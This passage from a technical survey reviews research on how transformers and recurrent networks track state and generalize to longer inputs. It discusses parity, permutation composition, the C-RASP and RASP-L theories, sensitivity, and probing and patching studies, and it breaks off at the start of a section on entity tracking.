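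The theorem also concerns a single vector, the input to the output head. For the sequence ACA, the growing store of keys and values still contains the first A, and Hu and colleagues accept that transformers hold belief states in a non-compact form. This leaves the narrower argument that next-token training gives a transformer no general reason to compress the relevant past into a fixed-size summary.

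Recurrent networks are under less pressure to summarise than the argument implies. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A recurrent network with a state of that size could store the raw text of any shorter training sequence. It must still carry the past forward in some form, but its limited size forces it to discard information only when inputs are longer.

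### Where looking back is the better method

Copying a random string, like recalling the paired symbols discussed earlier, has no compact state. An alphabet of D letters gives D^L strings of length L, and a recurrent network needs to be in a different state after reading each one. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a network with |S| possible states makes errors on more than a fraction 1 − |S|/D^L of these strings.

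They also construct a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same run of tokens in the input, and outputs the token that came next. With n = 1, the lookup is ambiguous for "bankbook", because b is followed once by a and once by o. With n = 2, it works because every pair of adjacent letters in the word is unique. The method can fail only if some run of n tokens repeats, which has a probability below L²/D^n for a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of size D. For 1,000 letters from an alphabet of 26, this bound is about 8% at n = 5 and less than one in 200,000 at n = 8. The network's width has to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

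Trained models behaved similarly. In one experiment, transformers with about 160 million parameters learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from a hundredth of the examples that the best fixed-state model needed. In another, Jelassi and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba and an LSTM failed almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. A transformer copied 1,000-token strings almost perfectly if some of its attention heads could attend only to the last few tokens and the others received no position information. Transformers with rotary position encodings, a common design, did much worse.

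Repeated runs of tokens were planted in the test strings to find out how the successful transformer copied. Repeats of up to four tokens had little effect on its accuracy, but longer ones lowered it, which suggests that the transformer matched runs of about five tokens. This memory-based method works on inputs twenty times longer than any in training, but it is less accurate when the input repeats longer runs of tokens.

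Another of their experiments changed only the order of the information. The model had to find a short run of tokens in a sequence and output what followed it. When the run came after the sequence, the fixed-state models would have had to store the whole sequence in advance, and they did badly beyond the training length of 30. When the run came first, they could search for it as they processed the sequence and store only the answer. They then generalized perfectly and beat two of the transformer designs. So the fixed-state models' success depended on whether they could identify what to store when it arrived.

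Chain of thought adds serial computation to a recurrent network, but it cannot restore input that the network's state has already dropped. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that a recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than its input cannot recall which symbol was paired with a given one, or decide whether a list of connections forms a tree, even with chain of thought. Adding a single transformer layer on top of the recurrent network removes this limit, and with chain of thought the combination can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. Wen and colleagues also trained small models on the tree task. Mamba's accuracy with chain of thought fell quickly as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes, but it was almost perfect when the model could search its input with queries.

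If some lookups generalize this well, the lack of an incentive to learn a compact state cannot by itself explain why other solutions fail out of distribution. We also need to explain which solutions training tends to produce.

### A preference for outputs that depend on few inputs

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty of parity to the number of input symbols that affect the answer at once. They use a measure called average sensitivity. For a string of n bits and a function with a yes-or-no answer, flip each bit in turn, count the flips that change the answer, and average this count over all strings:

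as_n(f) = average over x of the number of positions i with f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is n. For example, 1 0 1 has an even number of ones, and each of its three neighbours, 0 0 1, 1 1 1 and 1 0 0, has an odd number. A function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1 at any length. Majority, which returns whether more than half the bits are ones, falls in between. At length 3, no flip changes the majority of 0 0 0 or 1 1 1, and two flips change it for each of the other six strings, so the average is 1.5. This average grows with the square root of n and is only about 8 at length 101.

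High sensitivity is a problem because attention averages its inputs. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 bits, flipping one of them moves the average by about a thousandth, and later layers have to magnify this into a completely different output. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard spread, can do this, but it can also magnify the effect of a small error in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if sensitivity grows in proportion to length, as it does for parity, then even a tiny random change to the weights substantially alters the output on long enough inputs. The good solutions therefore lie in narrow minima of the loss, which training has trouble finding. A model whose weights are slightly off may do well at the training length and fail at longer ones.

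Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers at lengths from 4 to 30 and then perturbed the weights. The damage increased steadily with length for parity, but for majority, the first bit and the mean, it was smaller by orders of magnitude and hardly grew. They also trained models on part of the input-output table of random 10-bit functions and had them predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, which is direct evidence that training favours less sensitive functions among those that fit the training data.

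A running state removes the sensitivity, because each update depends on only two bits. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out the running parity, its solution stayed robust to weight changes at lengths of around 300. They prove that the same holds for any finite automaton whose states the model writes out one by one. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds the same linear growth in sensitivity for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether one graph node can be reached from another.

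The sensitivity account and the incentive argument lead to different conclusions about the example with A and B. On the sensitivity account, longer sequences should be no harder, because the last token depends on one earlier token and the sensitivity stays at 1 however many neutral tokens come between them. A transformer could solve the task at every length without keeping the letter in its final-layer vectors. Parity is hard because all the symbols must be combined in a few parallel steps, and Hahn and Rofin speculate that every differentiable parallel computation of bounded depth has this limitation. If they are right, unrestricted access to memory is not what makes parity hard.

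Their theorem is narrower than that speculation. It applies to very long inputs and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other, unlike the language models described so far. It describes the shape of the loss but doesn't establish what path training takes through it.

### A preference for short programs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) proposes that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. RASP-L is a programming language designed to match the transformer architecture. Its programs have no loops or branches and use only small numbers. Each line takes up at most one layer and either transforms every position separately or, like attention, selects earlier positions and combines their values. A program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do other arithmetic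 on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if one set of weights can solve the task at all lengths, a simple RASP-L program describes that solution, and the training data are varied enough to rule out every shorter program that would fail on longer inputs. The variety of the training data mattered in a task where the model received two numbers and had to count from the first to the second. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens counted almost perfectly at 100 tokens, but models trained on a single length did not generalize at all.

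Transformers also generalized on three other tasks with short programs: sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying strings without repeated symbols. All of these programs look back at the input instead of carrying a summary forward. Zhou and colleagues could find no simple program for parity, ordinary addition, or copying strings made of only two symbols. For parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

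This account can guide changes to a task. Zhou and colleagues wrote the digits of a sum in reverse order and labelled their positions, so that each carry depended only on nearby digits and the digit just written. This shortened the program required, and most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits then succeeded at 50, even when a carry ran through the entire number. A badly designed set of intermediate steps lengthened the program for finding the most frequent symbol, which made that task harder.

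The conjecture's weak point is that RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large, randomly initialized transformer mixes many computations before any useful one stands out.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turn the conjecture into a theorem about an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner picks one of the simplest transformers that are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens. Simplicity is measured by a penalty on layers, heads, numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention between distant positions. They prove that, once n is large enough, this learner is correct on every input up to length n if one fixed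 algorithm of a suitable kind solves the task at all lengths. The algorithm may use position only in limited ways, such as referring to the previous token or to every third one. The result holds because a bounded penalty leaves finitely many candidate algorithms, and longer training inputs eliminate the wrong ones.

To show which tasks qualify, they use a language called C-RASP, in which information moves between positions only by counting:

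C(i) = number of positions j ≤ i at which B(j) is true

Programs can compare such counts. To check whether brackets of one type balance, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the string if the totals are equal at the end and the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. In "())(", the totals are equal, but the first three characters include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the program rejects it. This method works at any length without updating a state. C-RASP cannot express parity because it has no way to reduce a count modulo 2.

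A transformer may still be able to represent a task outside C-RASP. But according to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), its size or weights would have to grow with input length, so a learner biased towards simple solutions should fail on longer inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C*-RASP, a variant that extends the guarantee to vocabularies that grow with the input.

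We can infer little about any particular training run from these guarantees. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) points out that the learner in them fits all shorter inputs perfectly, which gradient descent on a finite sample may not do. Chen and colleagues and Izzo and colleagues began to analyse the finite case in 2025. Huang and colleagues' theorem also does not specify the training length at which success begins.

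### How the theories compare with trained models

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) rates C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalization so far, while acknowledging several problems with it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared C-RASP with six other theories. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256, using three model sizes, nine position encodings and five random starts. A task counted as solved if any one model stayed above 90% accuracy, adjusted for chance, at every size. This standard is generous, since balanced brackets of one type with unlimited nesting counted as solved on the strength of a single random start in one of the 27 configurations.

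C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. The sensitivity account got five of six right, but it covers only functions of random bits. RASP-L was not among the seven theories. On four of the tasks, its predictions can be read off Zhou and colleagues' programs and compared with the others:

| Task | Sensitivity | RASP-L | C-RASP | Any model correct up to size 256? |
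|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Not hard | Easy | Easy | Yes |
| Parity | Hard | Hard | Hard | No |
| Binary addition | Not hard | Hard | Hard | No |
| One-step lookup | Does not apply | Easy | Hard | Yes |

In the one-step lookup, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. C-RASP, the most accurate of the seven theories, wrongly rules this out because it can count tokens but cannot choose where to look based on their content, which is the operation the incentive argument is about. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for one family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m, any C-RASP program must grow roughly as 2^m/m, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width only proportional to m.

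Chaining lookups was much harder. The small transformers learned a two-step lookup only at size 8 and never learned a three-step one, even when the test inputs were as long as the training inputs. Most of the theories predict that both should be easy to learn. Training did not find these solutions even though a transformer can represent them.

The parity results show that a prediction can be correct for the wrong reason. In the main training setup, the models reached only 50 to 59% accuracy on their own training examples of eight bits. They could have fitted all 256 such strings by memorizing the answers, so C-RASP's limits on a single solution for all lengths don't explain the failure. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity is closest to the real cause, although the sensitivity theorem is about very long inputs and eight bits is very short. Hahn and Rofin, using a different setup,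 trained 39 transformers that fitted parity at 25 bits, so the eight-bit result may depend on details of training.

The choice of training targets also mattered. Altabaa and colleagues' models could not learn to report whether a graph contained a given connection when the only target was the final answer, but they did learn it when the targets covered every connection in the graph.

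## Training experiments on simple state-tracking tasks

When a task has a known state, researchers can check every answer and vary sequence length, the number of states and the number of labels one at a time. Much of the evidence that transformers learn solutions tied to their training range comes from such experiments.

### Success within the training range

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 finite automata, including counters with two to eight states, rearrangements of four and five objects, nested brackets and the agent on a line of cells. The models used the GPT-2 architecture with 1 to 16 layers. They read sequences of 100 random inputs and had to output the state after each input. During training, they were given the correct state at every position. Each run used at most five million freshly drawn sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so memorizing answers could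 not have helped.

For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same length. One or two layers were enough for brackets, parity and the line of cells, whereas S5 needed 13. The depth needed did not always follow the theory. The even rearrangements of four objects (A4) have a constant-depth solution and those of five objects (A5) probably do not, yet the transformers needed ten layers for A4 and only seven for A5. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because each A5 label identifies one of 60 states and so carries more information than an A4 label, which identifies one of 12. The limits on constant depth also matter little at a length of only 100.

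With eight layers, the median accuracy on parity was 84.9%, lower than the best run's, and some models lost accuracy as training went on. Accuracy per state is also a lenient measure for long sequences. If a model got 1% of states wrong and the errors were independent, 63% of its 100-step sequences would contain at least one error.

In models that tracked the agent on a line, some attention heads spread their weight evenly over past moves, and others focused on the most recent visit to a wall. This matches the two-layer solution that Liu and colleagues had worked out by hand, which computes the position from past moves instead of updating it after each one.

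### Failure on longer inputs

Two studies from July 2022 had already found that transformers fail at such tasks beyond the training length. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. These are the best scores on six of the tasks, in percent:

| Task | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM | Chance |
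|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 52.0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Modular arithmetic | 24.2 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Position on a ring of cells | 61.9 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Sorting | 91.9 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 20 |
| Reversing a string | 62.3 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 50 |
| Duplicating a string | 52.8 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 50 |

The first three tasks have a compact state, and only the recurrent networks solved them. Reversing or duplicating a string requires remembering all of it, and the recurrent networks did about as badly as the transformer on both tasks. Sorting depends only on how often each symbol occurs, which attention can compute by averaging, and the transformer did far better at it than the simple RNN.

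Delétang and colleagues examined a simple RNN that had learned parity and found that its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the last symbol. The network had learned a compact state, though with twice as many values as it needed. The researchers suspected that the transformers failed because of their positional encodings, an explanation that does not involve the lack of a compact state.

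*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned four of Google's LaMDA language models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. For parity, the training strings had 10 to 21 bits. Accuracy was almost perfect within that range and fell quickly outside it, and model size made little difference. LaMDA is several generations old, but the experiment shows that pretraining on ordinary text and 260 times more parameters were not enough to fix the problem.

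Liu and colleagues found the same drop in accuracy on longer inputs. Besides testing parity with unusual frequencies of ones, they trained transformers on 40-symbol inputs and tested them on lengths from 8 to 128. On both parity and nested brackets, the transformers' accuracy fell sharply just beyond 40 symbols, while an LSTM's accuracy stayed perfect. Randomly shifting the position codes during training reduced the errors considerably but did not eliminate them, so unfamiliar positions explain only part of the drop.

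They then tried to make the transformer use a running state by training it with a scratchpad, where the correct state appears in the text after each input. For the inputs 1 0 1 1, the running parity is 1 1 0 1, so the model reads input 1, state 1, input 0, state 1, input 1, state 0, input 1, and has to write state 1. It needs only the last state and the newest input to do this. At test time, the model writes all the states itself.

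The scratchpad alone did not improve length generalization. The training data still lets a model ignore the written states and count the raw inputs as before. Liu and colleagues then added a recency bias, which gives tokens less attention weight the further back they are. With both changes, the transformer was as accurate as the LSTM at every frequency and length they tested.

This result supports the claim that the lack of a compact state causes the failures. Both versions had a compact state available in the text, and the errors disappeared only when the attention pattern favoured using it. However, a recency bias also changes how the network handles position, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of using the state. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias would not help without the written states, since parity depends equally on inputs at every distance.

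The newest experiment of this type separates restricted memory from repeated computation. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, gave small transformers a starting assignment of five coloured balls to five holders, followed by a series of swaps. Training covered 2 to 10 swaps, and only the final assignment served as a label. They compared ordinary transformers with looped ones that run the same block of layers once for every swap in the input. These are the percentages of sequences for which the models got all five holders right:

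| Model | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers | 100 | 28.1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, 12 wider layers | not given | 38.1 | 0 |
| Looped, 1 layer | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Looped, 4 wider layers | not given | 99.4 | 35.1 |

Five rounds of an associative scan cover 19 swaps, so the seven-layer model's failure is not obviously due to too few layers. In each loop, the looped models can attend to every earlier token, as ordinary transformers can, so they do not have to compress the past into a fixed-size state. They differ from ordinary transformers in applying one set of weights repeatedly and in doing more computation on longer inputs, and one or both of these differences must have produced the gain. Access to every earlier token therefore does not by itself prevent a model from generalizing to somewhat longer inputs, but no model in the study remained useful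 at 40 to 80 swaps.

### The cost of learning several lengths

These failures are all out-of-distribution, so one possible response is to train on every length that matters. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much data that would take, in more than 200,000 training runs. Their main task was adding a list of numbers modulo m (parity when m = 2), and they repeated part of the study with rearrangements of five objects. They compared a six-layer transformer with an LSTM and with a linear recurrent network whose update matrix depends entirely on the input.

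The minimal sample size for each task, N*, is the smallest number of training sequences with which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five random starts each) solves new sequences of the same kind. The search for N* stopped at 16 million sequences.

They also varied where the labels appear. For the list 2 1 0 3 4 and modulus 5, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, and the three formats require these outputs:

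| Format | Required output |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0, after the whole list |
| Chain of thought | 2 3 3 1 0, after the whole list |
| Aligned | 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, each as the matching number arrives |

The choice of format could change the required data by a factor of a thousand or more. With lengths drawn evenly from 2 to 20, the models needed this many training sequences:

| Format | Transformer, modulus 2 | LSTM, modulus 2 | Transformer, modulus 5 | LSTM, modulus 5 |
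|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | not learned | 64 | not learned | not learned |
| Chain of thought | 744 | 13,400 | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Aligned | 2,000 | 2 | 2 million | 80 |

At modulus 5, the transformer needed over a thousand times more data with aligned labels than with chain of thought. The paper's text understates this gap as one order of magnitude. With chain of thought, the transformer can compute each new sum by looking up only the previous sum and one number from the list. With aligned labels, it has to compute each sum from the raw numbers in a single pass.

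The LSTM did best with aligned labels, which match its step-by-step updates. Two sequences were enough for parity, presumably because even two can cover all four cases of the flipping rule. In the chain-of-thought format, the LSTM must read the whole list before it writes the first sum. Its fixed-size state therefore has to hold the entire list, and a task with two or five states becomes a test of recall. The linear recurrent network needed only ten sequences at modulus 5 with aligned labels, but it did not learn the chain-of-thought format at all at length 20. A comparison that used only one format could therefore favour either transformers or recurrent networks, depending on the format.

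The transformer could learn one length at a time very cheaply. For lists of exactly 30 numbers at modulus 5, it needed 34 chain-of-thought examples. For a mixture of lengths from 2 to 30, it needed 1,700. Ebrahimi and colleagues summarise this kind of difference in a sharing factor:

κ = (N*_2 + N*_3 + … + N*_L) / N*_joint

The numerator is the total data needed to train a separate model for each length from 2 to L. The denominator is the data a single model needs to learn all of these lengths together. If training on one length also helps with others, joint training needs less data and κ is above 1. A value near 1 means that joint training needs about as much data as training separate models, and a value below 1 means that it needs more.

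For the transformer, κ was close to 1 or lower in all three formats. It was lowest, at 0.28, with chain of thought at modulus 5 and lengths 2 to 10. Joint training took about 1,100 sequences there, so the nine separate models needed only about 300 in total. For the recurrent networks, κ was far above 1 with outcome-only and aligned labels, but close to 1 with chain of thought. Mamba was much closer to the transformer than to the other recurrent networks. The pattern was similar for rearrangements of five objects and for small transformers with the more recent Llama 3 and Pythia architectures.

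Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length, and that these solutions interfere with each other in chain of thought. The 0.28 has another possible explanation. When the model writes its running sums after a list of n numbers, the next number it needs is always the same distance back, and that distance depends on n. A model trained on a single length has to learn only one distance, while a joint model has to work out the distance for each list. The joint model could therefore use the same addition rule for all lengths and still need more data, because finding the right number is harder.

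Tests at twice the maximum training length support the same conclusion. The transformer never scored above 0.04 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), even with chain of thought. With chain of thought, the latest state was already written in the text and each update was a single addition, so the lack of a compact state can't explain this failure. More likely, the model could not find the right number in a longer list, and the position codes for the extra length were also new to it. The recurrent networks were also near chance with chain of thought, but they were mostly perfect with aligned labels.

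One comparison in the aligned results suggests that data requirements also reflect how hard a model is to train. At modulus 5, the transformer needed 9,200 sequences when all had length 20, but two million when lengths ranged from 2 to 20. A length-20 sequence with a label at every position already contains labelled examples of every shorter length. Mixing the lengths roughly halves the number of labels per sequence, which is far too small a change to explain a 200-fold increase.

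Across formats and models, a high sharing factor correlated with success at double length. This is expected if the recurrent networks reuse a single update rule, but the correlation doesn't establish that they do. Ebrahimi and colleagues credit step-by-step updating, but the models that updated this way always had a different architecture too, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of updating and architecture.

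### Sparse labels and Python traces

Real-world sequences rarely come with a label for every state. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by randomly removing state labels from the training data while leaving the inputs unchanged. On S5 with 100 inputs, the transformer's accuracy fell as labels became rarer, but the LSTM's did not. The transformer handled missing labels well on parity. Labels that were always present but revealed only part of the state, such as which object was in first place, were much less of a problem, and the best transformers still reached at least 99.6% accuracy on every task with such labels.

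A transformer can learn to track state when trained with only final labels. Jung and colleagues trained a seven-layer model this way to track up to ten swaps of five objects. But they used 12.8 million examples, and they started with two swaps and slowly increased the number.

Language models usually learn from text that reveals states only occasionally. To imitate this, *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns rearrangements of five objects into transcripts of interactive Python sessions. Commands such as "a, b = b, a" rearrange the variables' values, and occasional print statements reveal part of the current state. The model is trained to predict the next token, and it has to track the variables to predict what a print statement will show.

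In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained transformer, was fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as the gap between print statements grew from one command to four. When each command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model did not learn the task.

This experiment's result is harder to interpret because print statements provide training labels but also put part of the state back into the text, where the transformer can look it up. With wider gaps between print statements, the model gets fewer labels and also has to track more commands without help. Liu and colleagues' experiment removed only the labels, so it is better evidence that sparse labels alone are a problem.

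Siems and colleagues also trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model, from scratch. Each model had 280 million parameters and was trained on 15,000 sessions of up to 64 commands, with at most eight commands between print statements. Only the DeltaNet that allowed negative eigenvalues learned to track the state, which it did with all five random starts. It continued to work on 128 commands with 16 between print statements.

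To see how the successful model worked, they examined the strength β with which each head writes to its state. One head in layer 12 almost always set β to 2, the value that lets a single update swap two entries. When they scaled down β for that head so that its eigenvalues could no longer be negative, accuracy fell substantially. Doing the same to any other head in the layer made no difference. This is direct evidence that the answers depend on a particular recurrent update, at least in this model.

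The transformer's failure is less conclusive, because 15,000 sessions with sparse labels may have been too few. Transformers needed a lot of data in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues' transformers did learn S5 on sequences of 100 inputs, but they had a label at every step and hundreds of thousands of training sequences or more.

### When a compact state drifts

A compact state with a fixed update rule doesn't guarantee success on long inputs either. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained recurrent networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs. They then found the longest test length, up to 1,000, at which the best version of each model stayed at or above 90% accuracy. These are some of their results for two-layer networks:

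| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Rearranging three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | not learned |

The simple RNN applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step, while the other three use linear updates. Suppose, for example, that a linear network tracks parity by storing +1 or −1 and multiplying by −1 whenever it reads a 1. If a small error turns +1 into 0.8, the next two flips give −0.8 and then 0.8 again, so the error never shrinks. A nonlinear update can shrink it by pushing the state back towards the nearer of +1 and −1 at each step.

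Chung and colleagues prove this in general. Take a series of inputs that returns every state to itself, such as the same swap done twice, and let F be its combined effect on the hidden vector. If F is linear apart from an added constant and restores the vector c of every state exactly, then

F(c + δ) − F(c) = δ

for any error δ in a direction that separates the states. The update preserves such errors as faithfully as it preserves the states themselves. A real network adds a small new error at each step, and if these mostly point the same way, the total grows in proportion to the length. On three-object rearrangements, the point at which the spread within a state reached half the distance between states predicted well where accuracy would break down.

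Some of the recurrent models failed on long inputs even though they carried a state and updated it step by step. Siems and colleagues' DeltaNet got perfect results, but this doesn't conflict with those failures because they tested it on only twice as many commands as in training. A transformer that recomputes the state from the original tokens has the advantage that it does not have to pass small errors from one step to the next.

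### What the simple tasks leave out

In these tasks, only the changes affect the answer, and the exact state is available for every sequence, so errors are easy to attribute to tracking. But most of the tasks are also unusually demanding. In parity and permutation composition, every input affects the final answer, whereas changes in ordinary text and programs often overwrite earlier ones. Liu and colleagues' transformers needed the fewest layers to learn tasks that require remembering only recent resets, so failures on permutations may exaggerate the difficulty of everyday state tracking.

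The usual format also makes it too easy to read each change, because a single token stands for the whole change. Jung and colleagues compared this format with one that spells out each swap in several tokens, as in "Entity 0 and Entity 3 swapped balls". With standard position codes, their one-layer looped transformer learned the training range perfectly in both formats, but on 11 to 19 swaps it got 18.0% of the sequences right with single tokens and only 0.3% with sentences. Without position codes, it reached 90.6% with single tokens but could not learn the sentence version at all. A model with a sound update rule can therefore still fail at reading a change out of a sentence.

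Real sequences also don't show every state change. Siems and colleagues consider a program that swaps two variables only if a random number is below one half. A reader of the code can't know which state the program is in, so the best summary is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Suppose the program starts with three items in order. It repeatedly either swaps the second and third items or leaves them in place, at random, and then prints the item in the second position, which is item 2 every time. Item 3 must then be in the third position. A natural linear update correctly sets the probability that item 2 is in the second position to 1, but its value for item 3 being in the third position falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. Correcting this requires rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, which a linear update cannot do. After enough repetitions,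 the value becomes too small for the computer to represent.

A linear recurrent model that tracks permutations perfectly may therefore struggle with real code. Siems and colleagues point out that designs that track state better on synthetic tasks have so far made only modest gains in language model tests.

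## What probes and interventions find inside trained models

Probes and activation patching give more direct evidence of the method a network has learned than accuracy scores, which rarely identify it. A probe tests what information the network's activations contain, and patching tests which activations affect its output.

### What each tool can prove

To look for parity inside a transformer, a researcher runs the model on many bit strings, records the activations at one layer and position, and labels each recording with the correct parity. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from some of the recordings. If the probe also predicts the labels of the remaining recordings, the activations contain the parity in a form that the probe can decode.

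A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the parity. The probe may also have done some of the computation itself, since a powerful probe can compute a quantity from information that the network merely passes along. Researchers guard against this by using linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, or by comparing the result with the same probe run on an untrained network. The information may still be present when a probe fails, because a linear probe can miss what the network stores in a nonlinear form.

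Activation patching starts with two inputs that have different answers, a clean one and a corrupted one. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted input but overwrites some of its activations with those from the clean run. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, measure the effect as

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the NLD is 6/8, or 0.75. A value near 1 means that the patched activations are enough to bring back the clean answer, and a value near 0 means that they make no difference to it. Patching locates the activations that matter but doesn't reveal what they represent, so the two tools work best together.

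### Permutations composed in parallel

Li, Guo and Andreas used both probes and interventions to study permutation composition. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for three objects and for five. They fine-tuned language models on 90% of the sequences and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small open model. The training data gave the correct arrangement after every permutation.

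Before looking inside the models, the researchers worked out what results each tool would give for four candidate algorithms. In the patching test, the clean and corrupted inputs differ only in the first permutation. The test patches every position from the start of the sequence up to some point, at a single layer, and measures how long this prefix must be to restore the clean answer.

| Algorithm | Prefix needed to restore the answer | Share of states a linear probe can read |
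|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one update per layer | Grows by one position per layer | Grows steadily with depth |
| Parallel: a fixed number of layers | Jumps to the whole sequence at a fixed layer | Jumps to all of them at a fixed layer |
| Associative: a scan over pairs | Doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative: parity in parallel, the rest by a scan | Doubles if the two answers have the same parity, otherwise jumps | Doubles, but parity alone is readable after a few layers |

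The trained models matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. Both patterns appeared with three objects and with five, and changing only the order of the training data could change which pattern a model matched. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of the sequential algorithm or of a fully parallel one, although a fully parallel solution exists for three objects.

The parity of a permutation is whether it amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, and knowing it rules out half of the possible arrangements. In the two-counter solution for three objects described earlier, parity is the counter of minus signs. The parity-associative models therefore computed one of the two counters in parallel and used a scan for the rest.

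The early layers of the parity-associative models contained attention heads that picked out the odd permutations. In one three-object model, the two clearest of these heads put significantly more weight on odd permutations than on even ones at 90% and 86% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative model, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths. The parity-associative models' activations also reflected parity. With three objects, the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the three even arrangements on one face and the three odd ones on the opposite face.

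The associative and parity-associative models were both nearly perfect up to about the training length, and their accuracy dropped steeply beyond it. The associative models generally stayed accurate at longer lengths. In the parity-associative models, the parity of the answer stayed correct at lengths where the full arrangement was already wrong, so the counting part worked at longer lengths than the scan. The drop could come from a scan that the network has learned only approximately, or from unfamiliar positions. A shortage of rounds does not obviously explain it, since the seven rounds needed for 100 permutations are enough for 128.

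A separate experiment trained five GPT-2 models in stages, on sequences of 10, 25, 50 and finally 100 permutations. All five mastered length 25. The associative models then succeeded at length 50, but the parity-associative ones did not.

Earlier training strongly influenced which algorithm a model learned. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were first trained on ordinary language, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases. Training first on parity alone pushed models towards the parity-associative algorithm, while training first to predict the next token in artificial documents with recurring topics always led to the associative one. Model size made little difference. The same architecture can therefore learn several solutions, depending partly on the data and starting weights.

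These results count against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that transformers learn only loose collections of lookups. The computation is orderly, and a linear probe can read the current arrangement, a compact state, from the upper layers. But the network seems to build that arrangement by combining permutations over ever longer runs, as in the scan described earlier, rather than by updating the previous arrangement. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so the real mechanism may contain parts that neither tool detected.

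### Boxes, objects and a removal tag

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied pretrained models on short English stories. Each story places objects in seven boxes, then changes the contents with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The story ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to complete the sentence. Most of the analysis used CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-70B, and both models are several generations old.

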